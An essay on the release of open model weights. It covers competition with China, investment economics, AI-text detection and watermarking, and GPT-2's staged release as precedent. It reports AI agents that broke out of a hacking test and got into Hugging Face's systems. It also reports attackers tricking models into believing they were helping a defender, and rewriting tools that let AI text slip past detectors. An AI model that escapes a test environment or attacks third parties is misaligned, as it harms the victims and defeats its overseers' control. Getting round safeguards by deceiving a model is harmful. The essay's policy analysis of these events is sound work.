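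Eight years later, the US government cited competition with China as a reason for openness. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that America needed leading open models because these could become global standards in business and research, though it left developers to decide whether to release their models openly. The July 2026 letter in favour of open weights (copy posted by Microsoft, 2026) made a similar case. Its signatories wrote that people would judge American leadership by whether the country built a strong open ecosystem that reached every sector, rather than by one frontier model.

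These arguments define winning the race differently. For Alexander, the winner was whoever first built a superhuman AI, while the letter's signatories measured success by how many people and businesses built on American technology. Publishing a strong model can help a country win customers abroad while also helping a foreign laboratory catch up.

Foreign governments don't want to depend on one American supplier. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* also raised this point. If American developers offer only closed models, those governments may turn to Chinese weights. This is another good reason for an American company to publish a useful model, but it doesn't require publishing the best one.

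Amodei thought the debate over open weights overlooked what would decide the race. In his July 2026 reply for Anthropic, he argued for limits on chip sales and distillation instead. He reasoned that more computing power produces more capable models, and that China makes too few chips to overtake the United States without American ones. Distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets developers partly escape the chip controls, though he did not think it could take Chinese models past American ones.

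Distillation also makes secrecy less effective at protecting a lead. A rival can train on a large number of the leading model's answers without seeing its weights or papers, and any company that sells access to a model has to give out answers. American companies may distill one another's models. According to AI Law Wiki, Musk appeared to admit in court that xAI had trained its models partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice he called standard in the industry.

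It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Action Plan, had since joined OpenAI when he tried Kimi K3. In a post that bubbles.town reproduced, he judged it about as good at programming tasks as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. He doubted that distillation could account for its performance. If he is right, action against distillation would slow Moonshot less than Amodei hoped.

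The chip controls may also have pushed Chinese companies towards open weights, as Shao and Graylin (2026) argued in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*. A company short of chips can publish its model and let foreign cloud providers run it for customers, while researchers around the world help to improve it. This explanation is plausible and doesn't contradict Amodei, who wanted chip controls to limit how powerful Chinese models became. But if it is right, stricter controls could lead to more Chinese releases.

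### Whether open models slow investment

In July 2026 Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", as cloudmagazin (2026) reported. He argued that open models do about as much as closed ones for the adoption of AI but discourage investment, which slows the improvement of the best models. He was surprised that people who wanted faster AI progress liked open models so much.

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and earns its developer $400 million a month above running costs until a comparable open-weight model appears. Competition then drives the profit to nearly nothing. If the open model appears after twelve months, the developer has earned $4.8 billion and can pay for its next model. If it appears after four, the developer has earned $1.6 billion, which does not cover the cost of training. Investors who expect the second outcome will not fund the training.

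Bostrom discussed an early form of this argument in 2016, drawing on the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A temporary monopoly keeps prices high, but the prospect of one gives companies a reason to invent. Bostrom thought openness might also speed up research by reducing duplicated work and legal costs, and he doubted that there was a general answer to whether it speeds up or slows down research overall. He also listed reasons companies might still invest in research if they shared the results. A company may profit from a related product or service that the invention makes more valuable, as when a software firm gives away its program and sells technical support.

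Shao and Graylin made a similar point in reply to Ball, noting that users of open models still pay companies to run them. Open models can therefore make money, but much of it may go to hosting companies that did not pay for the training. Bostrom's point is stronger when applied to chipmakers and cloud companies. If free models increase demand for their products, these companies have a reason to fund training, and total investment might not fall even if selling access to models became a poor business.

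*Open-source communism*, a reply on Substack, objected that Ball was applying economic intuitions to a field that had behaved differently from traditional markets. Spending so far fits that objection. Shao and Graylin put the expected capital spending of large American technology companies at $1 trillion, when open models were only months behind. But nobody knows how much the companies would have spent without that competition, and investors may have committed some of the money before they saw how quickly open models could catch up. Altman's 2022 email is modest evidence for Ball's mechanism, since it shows that the head of a leading laboratory expected a free model to scare off investors, though he meant those backing newcomers.

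Ball thought a world dominated by open models would probably end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, which he considered dystopian. Frontier development might not slow down in that case, because a government can pay for training without expecting a profit.

The same economics also make each delay more expensive, although someone who fears a race might welcome a slower frontier because it would leave more time for safety research. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in June 2026 that laboratories depend on the few months after a release, before competition reduces their margins, and that every week of delay shortens that period. In the example above, a month of extra testing costs the developer a twelfth of its income from the model if the open rival is a year away, and a quarter if it is four months away. The leader in Ball's account risks only money by pausing, whereas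 Bostrom's risked losing control of the future, but the pressure to cut testing short is similar and doesn't depend on a hard takeoff.

### The conditions in late 2026

The early argument concerned a careful leading developer that published its work. By 2026, the leading American laboratories kept their strongest models closed, and most of the best open weights came from companies that trailed them. A single laboratory can therefore no longer protect its lead just by keeping its own work private, because its followers have their own researchers, can use one another's published weights, and can train on the answers of the leader's models through distillation.

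Open weights still bring more developers close to the front, as Bostrom expected, but they do not make those developers equal. Alexander imagined that Dr. Amoral could download the plans and switch on a superintelligence, but someone who downloads Kimi K3 still needs a lot of computing power to build anything better. Sutskever's condition that the unscrupulous developer have an overwhelming amount of hardware now matters more, which helps explain why Amodei and others turned to chips.

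The control problem remains unsolved, and Amodei listed serious alignment problems among the dangers governments should test models for. A hard takeoff, the other condition, has not happened, and fewer people now base their arguments on one. Without a hard takeoff, a developer that falls a few months behind is more likely to catch up, and people have more chance to notice faults in a hasty developer's system before it becomes too capable to correct.

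Bostrom's six-month pause is now a practical question. If a leading developer stopped for six months and the others kept their pace, the lags measured in 2026 imply that open-weight models would overtake it in general ability and roughly catch up in hacking. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* raised a related problem with AI 2027, a detailed forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one branch of the forecast, the leaders slow down, and open models could then be much riskier.

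A pause by the leader would soon slow the followers too if they mostly distil its models, but it might not if Ball is right about Kimi. Other closed laboratories may also trail the leader by less than any open-weight developer does, so closing every open model would not restore a twelve-month margin.

Mandatory testing could make the margin matter less, because a developer with a two-month lead keeps it through a six-month delay if every other developer is delayed equally. The tests Amodei proposed would have this effect within the countries that adopted them. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thought that might be possible, at least for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

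## The argument that detection and defence require access

Rival developers are not the only people who want a leading developer's model. Researchers who try to recognise AI-written text, look for faults in AI systems or protect computer networks want it too. In 2019 their needs supplied the best argument that publishing a text generator would make people safer, and supporters of open weights now argue much the same about models that can hack. The argument combines three claims:

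- To detect what a model writes, people need the model.
- To find a model's flaws, outsiders need its weights.
- To defend against attackers who have a capable model, people need one that is equally capable.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

### Grover as its own detector

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model built to study how to catch machine-written news. Grover appeared three months after GPT-2 and had the same design, but was trained on 120 gigabytes of news. Given a headline, a publication and a date, it wrote a matching article. Readers rated propaganda from real websites an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten it.

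To test detection, the team had Grover write 10,000 articles from the headlines and other details of real stories published in April 2019, and collected another 10,000 that people had written. Each detector learned from 5,000 articles of each kind and then labelled 8,000 new ones, where guessing would be right half the time. The detectors included Grover itself, in a copy saved slightly earlier in its training, as well as GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that analyses text but is not designed to write it. Against articles by the largest Grover, they scored as follows:

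| Detector | 1.5 billion parameters | About 350 million | About 120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 91.6% | 79.5% | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | – | 70.1% | 67.7% |
| BERT | – | 68.0% | 67.2% |

Zellers and colleagues summarised this as 92% for Grover against 73% for the best alternative, although their detailed results put the alternative at 70.1%. The comparison overstates Grover's advantage, because the 92% detector was more than four times the size of any rival. Grover led GPT-2 by 9.4 points among detectors of about 350 million parameters, and by 3.6 points among the smallest. Part of that remaining lead may come from the training data, since Grover was trained only on news and GPT-2 on many kinds of web pages.

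The researchers had a plausible explanation for the rest. A model writes by repeatedly choosing from a list of possible next words. If every word is allowed, it sometimes picks a very unlikely one, and the text drifts further from normal writing as it goes on. Developers can prevent this by ruling out the least likely words, but then the text lacks the unlikely words that people occasionally use. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of falling in the permitted range, the chance that all 500 words of an article do so is 0.96^500, or less than one in 700 million. A detector can pick up the absence of unlikely words only if it ranks words much as the generator did, and a near-copy of the generator does this best.

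Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing generators was critical, because people would otherwise have little recourse against those who misused them. But some of their results suggest that access to a related generator is enough for detection. A Grover detector recognised news stories by the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. When detectors had only a few articles by the largest Grover to train on, adding articles by a smaller version raised their accuracy from about 50% to about 78%.

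### GPT-2's samples and detector

In May 2019, OpenAI tried giving researchers text generated by a model without the model itself. It published roughly two million GPT-2 samples, about 250,000 from each of the model's four versions under each of two methods of choosing words, along with some of the human writing that GPT-2 was trained on. OpenAI hoped this would let a wider range of researchers study detection, bias and misuse.

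OpenAI built the detector that reached about 95% accuracy that November from RoBERTa rather than GPT-2. RoBERTa is a Facebook model that cannot readily generate text, and OpenAI trained it on GPT-2's output. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 model of the same size at detection, and noted that this partly contradicted the Grover result. A model designed only for analysis can use the words on both sides of a given word, whereas a generator like GPT-2 uses only those before it. Building the detector therefore required plenty of GPT-2's output but not its weights.

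However, the training text had to come from the right version of the model. In one test, a detector trained on output from the smallest GPT-2 classified the largest one's output with 79.3% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for a detector trained on output from the largest. Attackers could also fine-tune the model. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76%. No fixed set of samples can include everything that fine-tuned versions might write, so researchers preparing for them have to fine-tune the model themselves.

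OpenAI could therefore cite detection as a reason to share GPT-2 with four research partners, and later as a reason to publish it. In November, OpenAI said it was releasing the full model's weights "to facilitate detection" of GPT-2's output. The need for detection justifies giving the model to someone outside the company, but it doesn't determine how many people should have it. If a few teams can build detectors for everyone, sharing the model with those teams is enough. Full release makes more sense if many people need to adapt a detector to their own websites, and if attackers can get an equivalent model anyway, as OpenAI believed by then.

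Solaiman and colleagues agreed with the Grover team that release helped defence, but pointed out that it also enables misuse and that defences can fail. Even the detector carried a risk, since someone could use it to check whether text would escape detection.

### Text detection since 2019

OpenAI tried again in January 2023 with a classifier for text from several companies' models. It caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. If a website used it on 10,000 articles, 100 of them AI-written, it would catch 26 of those and wrongly flag 891 of the others. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy, according to a notice on *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). OpenAI had the weights of all its own models, so access did not guarantee a good detector.

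By late 2026 the best detectors were far better. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose AI models to judge from a single document whether a person or an AI had written it. On 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. (One of the authors works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind.) On the same imaginary website, a detector this accurate would catch 97 of the 100 machine-written articles and wrongly flag about one.

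These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a generator is its own best detector. Across 61 models, detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability. In a check on stories, Desai and colleagues found little sign that models were better at recognising their own writing. The best detectors were also closed models. On a smaller set of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 judged who had written the prose with 94% accuracy, compared with 83% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model tested. Someone who wants to recognise AI writing is now better off paying for a closed model than downloading an open one.

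Identifying which company's model wrote a text is harder when the model is open. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model tested was right for more than 35% of texts from the other eight developers. The models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's, perhaps because of distillation.

A determined person can still defeat the detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests of Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on the abstracts of research papers. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts that had been reworked by software designed to make AI text sound human. Pangram also flagged 64–80% of the abstracts that people had written and AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Whether those were mistakes depends on how much editing makes a text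 "AI-written", and developers of detectors disagree about that. Detection now works very well on undisguised text, but the propagandists whom people worried about in 2019 would have good reason to disguise theirs.

### Watermarks in downloadable models

A developer can also make its model's text easier to recognise. Each time a hosted model generates a word, the service can use a secret key to favour some of the likely words over others. Readers do not notice, but a program with the key can count the favoured words. If the key favours half the vocabulary at each step, about half the words in ordinary writing will be favoured ones. About one in a billion ordinary 400-word texts would contain at least 260 of them by chance.

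This kind of watermarking fails when users have the weights. The service applies the key after the model calculates how likely each word is, so anyone running a downloaded model can skip that step. The developer has to train the watermark into the weights instead, where later changes to the model can weaken it. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested the existing methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) against four common changes: storing the weights less precisely, deleting some of them, merging the model with another, and fine-tuning. No method survived all four, though most survived some.

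Newer watermarks last longer, but fine-tuning still erodes them. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes one that outlasted three rivals on Meta's Llama 2, although all four weakened. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, then tested OpenStamp on Llama 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. After they compressed the models or deleted 30% of the weights, the detector still recognised 86–95% of the marked text. After a short round of fine-tuning, it recognised 28.8% from one model and 11.6% from the other. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports 70% for a different method after 300 steps of fine-tuning, and 37% after 1,500.

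People fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, so a watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Hugging Face hosted almost 200,000 edited models when Gloaguen and colleagues wrote their paper.

In June 2026 the European Union published a voluntary code to help companies meet new labelling duties that would apply from 2 August (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The first draft suggested that developers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Such marks would help identify text from people who use a model unchanged, but someone who wants unmarked text could fine-tune the model or choose another one.

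### Watching accounts instead of texts

In 2019, OpenAI expected detectors to struggle as models improved, since a perfect generator's text would look exactly like a person's. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended also looking at the circumstances in which text appears online, such as how quickly someone wrote it and how many accounts share an internet address.

The Middlebury Institute's work showed how a weak detector could still be useful. Grover caught only a small share of the text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, but it almost never flagged genuine writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred were grounds for suspicion. Suppose a detector catches 2% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags one human post in 10,000. It would flag about ten of 500 posts from a network of automated accounts, but most likely none of 500 posts from real people.

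The operator of a hosted model has much better information than this, because it does not have to guess whether a model wrote something and can connect each request with the account's earlier ones. A question about a company's network may look harmless on its own but suspicious after fifty others about the same company. Monitoring is also more useful against hacking and biological weapons, the main worries of the later debate, because they may not leave any published text to examine.

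A developer has no such record for a downloaded model, so anyone who expects to be banned from a service has a reason to download a model instead. David Bianco, a security specialist at the networking company Cisco, wrote that state-sponsored groups had done this after leading AI services banned them (Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*). Monitoring can replace text detection only for people who keep using a monitored service.

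### Finding flaws with and without the weights

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter published by Nvidia argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They wrote that open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, much as programmers examine open-source software.

Some research does require access to a model's weights. Gloaguen, Shekhar and their colleagues had to alter models' weights to see whether a watermark survived, which nobody can do through a chat service. OpenAI had the weights of gpt-oss, so it could test the model before release by retraining it to be harmful. Outsiders can now run the same test on any open-weight model without asking permission.

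Another example concerns AI detectors that schools use, such as GPTZero and Pangram. Companies first train a base model, which only continues text, and then train it further to follow instructions as an assistant. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. GPTZero and Pangram often judged the base models' writing to be overwhelmingly human, but not the assistants' writing. The researchers concluded that the detectors were mostly recognising habits from the later training. They could make the comparison because Meta and Alibaba publish both kinds of model, whereas developers of closed models usually sell only the assistant.

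None of these studies strictly requires public access to the weights. A developer could let selected researchers query its base model, or it could run their modifications on its own computers and send back the results. It could also share the model privately, as OpenAI did with some of its GPT-2 partners.

Supervised access also lets outsiders study models that nobody would want to publish. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and got into Hugging Face's systems. One was an internal prototype, which OpenAI then encrypted and closed to its own researchers. OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how the models had behaved and would publish their findings and the terms of their work. Open weights would help in such a case only if OpenAI published the prototype, which would make its hacking skills available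 to everyone.

Under supervised access, the developer decides who may study the model and what they may try. Open weights let in people whom no company would have selected, such as the two Brown students who replicated GPT-2. They also let researchers pursue new questions partway through a project without negotiating access again. The claim that outsiders need the weights is too strong for any particular study, but public weights allow a wider and more independent search.

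Even when someone finds a flaw in an open-weight model, the developer cannot correct the copies that people have already downloaded. However, in his reply for Anthropic, Amodei thought some new training methods might make such models safer.

### The blocked investigation at Hugging Face

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before it knew whose models had carried it out. Fortune (2026) reported that it was among the first real-world attacks AI agents had carried out on their own. The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company's security team wanted to use AI to help work out what they had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried leading commercial models. The providers blocked the requests, which included real attack commands from the log, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

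The team then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. It completed work in hours that would usually take days. Because the model ran in-house, the log, and the passwords and keys that the attackers had targeted, never left the company.

The safeguards were blunt because defensive work often looks just like hacking, and in other recent attacks intruders had tricked models into believing they were helping a defender, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity to an older model, and OpenAI had designed GPT-5.6 Sol to block such work.

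Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. His company's business depends on open models. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, where it wrote that the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told AsiaOne that American companies should keep their safeguards but rethink who gets access to what. OpenAI made such a change after the attack when it admitted Hugging Face to a programme for trusted security teams.

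Eight days after disclosing the break-in, Hugging Face signed the letter that Nvidia published. The signatories wrote that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. The incident supports a slightly different claim, that defenders need a model that is good enough for the work and that they can get to do it. Hugging Face had access to stronger models than GLM-5.2 but could not get them to do the job. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation, even though it was months behind the best closed models at hacking and the attacking models included one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

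Trusted access would have solved that problem if OpenAI had granted it in advance. It is harder to arrange for every hospital, small business and volunteer programmer who might one day need it. Anyone with the hardware and skill can use open weights without approval. Bianco pointed out that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly.

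### What decides the offence–defence balance

Even if defenders need a capable model, they may not gain more than attackers when everyone gets one. Suppose attackers and defenders start looking for the same software flaw on the same day. Each would find it in 100 days unaided, or in 5 with a strong model, and defenders need another 20 days to get a fix to users. With or without the model, attackers would have 20 days to exploit the flaw before the fix arrived.

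| Who has the model | Attackers find the flaw | Users have the fix | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 100 | Day 120 | 20 |
| Attackers only | Day 5 | Day 120 | 115 |
| Everyone | Day 5 | Day 25 | 20 |
| Defenders only | Day 100 | Day 25 | 0 |

The signatories are right that defenders are worst off when only attackers have the model. But in this example, giving it to everyone returns users to the 20 days of exposure they had before it existed. Defenders are better off than before only if they get the model first, as in Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos, or if they use it better than attackers do.

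Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford gave a more general account in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They considered the publication of AI research, and argued that whether it helps attackers or defenders more depends on several things:

- whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway;
- how well each side can understand and use it;
- how many more people would work on a defence after publication;
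- whether an effective defence is possible;
- how difficult and expensive it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed many of their ideas about publication from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because someone can usually write and distribute a fix, but they argued that researchers should not assume the same of AI research. Their questions also apply to weights, but turning a research paper into a working system takes skill, while a trained model already works. Releasing weights is therefore likely to help unskilled attackers and defenders more than publishing a paper does.

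Amodei's example of a virus turned into a weapon differs from software on almost every question. He thought an attacker might need only widely available materials, while the defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. An AI model might speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. The model might also enable many would-be attackers to make a weapon they could not make without help.

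The number of defenders also makes the letter's claim much stronger for software than for biology. Relatively few organisations develop vaccines, and an AI company could vet them and give them access to a closed model, so publishing the weights would help them little more. In computing, almost every organisation has systems to protect, and no company could vet them all.

Amodei wanted testing before release to settle whether a model would help attackers or defenders more. Tests can measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a weapon or break into a network, and perhaps how much it helps a defender find a flaw. Regulators would have to estimate separately how soon a hospital will install an update or a government will deliver a vaccine, because testing a model cannot measure those delays.

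## Release decisions as precedents

What a developer does with one model can affect what other developers do with the next. Some supporters of OpenAI's caution in 2019 relied on this more than on any danger from GPT-2 itself. They expected much more capable models to follow, and thought developers would handle those better after practising on a fairly harmless one. Their argument has three premises:

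- Developers will eventually build models that are dangerous to release.
- Earlier decisions will influence what they do with those models.
- A practice that people learn on a harmless model will also suit a dangerous one.

If all three are true, a developer can be right to withhold a model that would have done no damage.

Even a tiny effect on later releases can seem to justify withholding a harmless model. Suppose withholding it costs its would-be users $1 million, and a reckless release some years later would do $10 billion of damage. Withholding is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the reckless release by more than one in 10,000. But nobody can measure so small an effect, and the same arithmetic can support releasing the model. If withholding also makes it slightly more likely that researchers stop sharing work worth $10 billion, the benefit disappears. The argument therefore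 depends on how people respond to one another's decisions.

People who call a decision a precedent may mean any of three things:

- An example shows other developers what they could do, and they are free to ignore it.
- An expectation exists once a developer that departs from a practice has to explain why, and loses standing with colleagues or customers if the explanation is poor.
- A rule exists once somebody, usually a government, can enforce it.

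A company can set an example alone, but it needs other developers to turn it into an expectation. It can also influence rivals without setting a precedent. In the 2022 email that Willison quoted, Altman expected a free model to discourage competitors whether or not they thought releasing it was right.

### The case for practising early

The idea of preparing norms in advance is older than GPT-2. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who both co-wrote the report, later helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2.

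*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested several alternatives to full openness for further study. Researchers could assess the risks of their work before publishing it, at least in sensitive fields such as computer security, though the report said this might be premature until more critical systems relied on AI. They could share some results only with organisations that had good security and followed suitable ethical norms. A company could also keep a system on its own computers and let customers use it as a service, which the report called "central access".

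One of their historical models was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists discussed the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. The conference promoted a moratorium on certain experiments and started both research into containing the organisms and a regulatory framework that could use the results. Leading scientists had acted together and regulation accompanied their restraint, but a single company announcing a decision has neither advantage.

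In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI gave no threshold for withholding work, so readers could not use the passage to decide whether the company should publish a particular model.

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 the following February, it quoted this passage and said the decision might mark the beginning of such concerns. It gave two reasons for caution. People might misuse GPT-2, and AI researchers would eventually have to work out publication norms, as biologists and computer security specialists had been doing for years. OpenAI hoped its experiment would serve as a case study for that work. The second reason could hold even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, which makes it hard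 to test.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) pointed out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that the second reason depends on how soon far more harmful systems will arrive. If they are coming soon, norms are worth developing even if current systems don't need them, but early practice is worth less if they are a long way off. Seven years passed between OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which was a long time for a new habit to last.

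### The argument in The Gradient

Two Stanford researchers debated OpenAI's decision in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang asked for the full model. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that society has to restrict the worst destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them, so this knowledge should spread as widely as possible. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let almost everybody alter them, and people learned to be sceptical.

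Zhang also thought OpenAI's record of publishing had inspired others to publish. He worried that if OpenAI stopped, they might stop too, ending the open-source culture that had helped AI advance so quickly. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, although he expected someone to post an equivalent within a few months. He wanted researchers to develop expectations and guidelines on "lower-consequence examples" before they faced harder ones. He also wanted laws, because he thought some organisation would eventually do anything that was profitable and legal. He argued that withholding the model would prompt discussion and give lawmakers some opportunity to respond.

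Zhang and Zelikman both thought other developers might copy OpenAI, but they disagreed about whether that would be good. Zhang's distinction also creates a problem for Zelikman, because if publicity is the best defence against a deceptive technology and restriction the best defence against a destructive one, practising on a text generator may teach developers the wrong lesson for a model that can help make a virus. Zelikman could reply that asking about misuse before release is a useful habit for both kinds of technology. That is a good reply, but it supports reviewing models more than withholding them.

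It was also unclear how new OpenAI's decision was. Zhang called it the first time an AI laboratory had refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. But Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that few researchers always published complete, working systems, and that many left out details needed to reproduce their results. Researchers often had practical or commercial reasons for this. OpenAI's decision was therefore new mostly because of the reason it gave, and other companies could follow its example without having the same concern about safety.

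### Leahy's symbolic decision and Crootof's norms

Connor Leahy's decision not to publish his copy of GPT-2 is the clearest case of someone acting on the precedent argument. He learned more about the possible dangers in an hour-long conversation with OpenAI staff, but it did not convince him to withhold the model. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. Leahy then wrote that someone would one day create something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. He wanted them to be able to delay a release for extra checks without facing ridicule or damaging their careers. Otherwise, he thought, competition would push everyone to take fewer precautions.

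His model turned out to be weak, which removed most of the usual reasons for withholding it, and he was at first inclined to publish it after all. He then decided not to, and called the decision mostly symbolic, a sign of good-faith cooperation before somebody else succeeded. In *Addendum*, he wrote that releasing the model "would undermine my overall message either way". He did see a small practical risk that someone might save computing time by building a better model from his.

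Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2, so his decision is weak evidence of what a person would do with a valuable model. His later record is more informative. He led EleutherAI, a volunteer open-source group, and has said that it delayed or withheld some discoveries and never released a model that would have advanced the frontier. By that standard he could have published his copy of GPT-2, because OpenAI already had a better model.

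The law professor Rebecca Crootof, who had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement, wanted the whole field to agree on norms. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, argued that the GPT-2 case was useful whether or not the model was dangerous. She listed questions for researchers to consider before publishing:

- Who or what might suffer, and how badly?
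- How likely is the harm, when might it happen, and would it last?
- Could anyone limit or reverse it?
- Would the people affected know about it, and could they get compensation?
- What benefits would others lose if the work stayed private?

She left open whether researchers, an independent board, a government or an international organisation should answer them. Different harms might need different bodies. To make the norms matter, she suggested that peer reviewers could ask about risks, funders could require a risk assessment, and the law could make companies liable for harm.

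AI research was still far from turning individual examples of limited release into shared expectations and, in some cases, rules. Crootof found only a few sets of ethical guidelines that acknowledged limited release could ever be right. The digital rights group EFF also criticized how OpenAI had begun. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld most of the model, but thought the release strategy could have been much better and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

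### What became of staged release

For a few months, some developers followed OpenAI's example. Crootof called the company a "norm entrepreneur", someone who tries to establish a new norm, and collected examples of its influence. The developers of Grover held back a large version of their model partly because of OpenAI's argument. Hugging Face limited the release of its chatbot, described how people could misuse it, and suggested ways to recognise misleading chatbots made by others.

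AI21 Labs only matched the size of model already public, so its caution depended on how much other developers had published. If every developer did the same, the least cautious would set the limit for all.

In August 2019, OpenAI predicted that staged release and sharing models with partners would together probably become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". CSET was more cautious in its review of the year, reporting that people working on AI policy had mostly welcomed the decision on GPT-2, that many machine learning researchers had criticised it, and that the field had not agreed on firm norms. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, which counts OpenAI among its members, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment". The Partnership later published six recommendations in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*. But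 in early 2023 the field still had no standards body for release decisions and no usual place to discuss them.

OpenAI abandoned staged release with its next major language model. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 as a service, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). One reason OpenAI gave for not open-sourcing the model was that sales would help pay for its work. Another, which VentureBeat quoted, was safety, because OpenAI could cut off a customer who used the service for spam or harassment but could not adjust access to an open-source model that turned out to be harmful.

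OpenAI's paid service closely resembled the central access that Brundage and colleagues had suggested studying two years earlier. As with staged release, OpenAI planned to widen access over time, but it could now reverse each step, which removed the main danger of staged release. The service also made money, which staged release did not. Companies need a norm to keep up a practice that brings in no revenue, but they will sell access without one as long as customers will pay. The spread of paid services is therefore poor evidence that other companies learned caution from GPT-2.

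Parts of OpenAI's 2019 procedure for releasing GPT-2 returned. Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos while withholding it from the public, and Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3. But developers followed no common timetable. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it unveiled the model, whereas OpenAI took almost nine months to release all of GPT-2.

### False alarm or rehearsal

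People now cite the release of GPT-2 as a precedent for opposite conclusions. Sceptics see it as a false alarm, because OpenAI warned of danger and then published the model anyway. Others see it as the first rehearsal for decisions about more dangerous models. OpenAI's own account, in its advice to NTIA on open weights, is closer to the second view. It described the staged release working as intended, with the lack of significant misuse at earlier stages giving it the confidence to release the full model.

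Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that OpenAI might have had the right idea at the wrong time. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's comparison with financial markets, where a trader may correctly predict what will happen but is unlikely to predict when.

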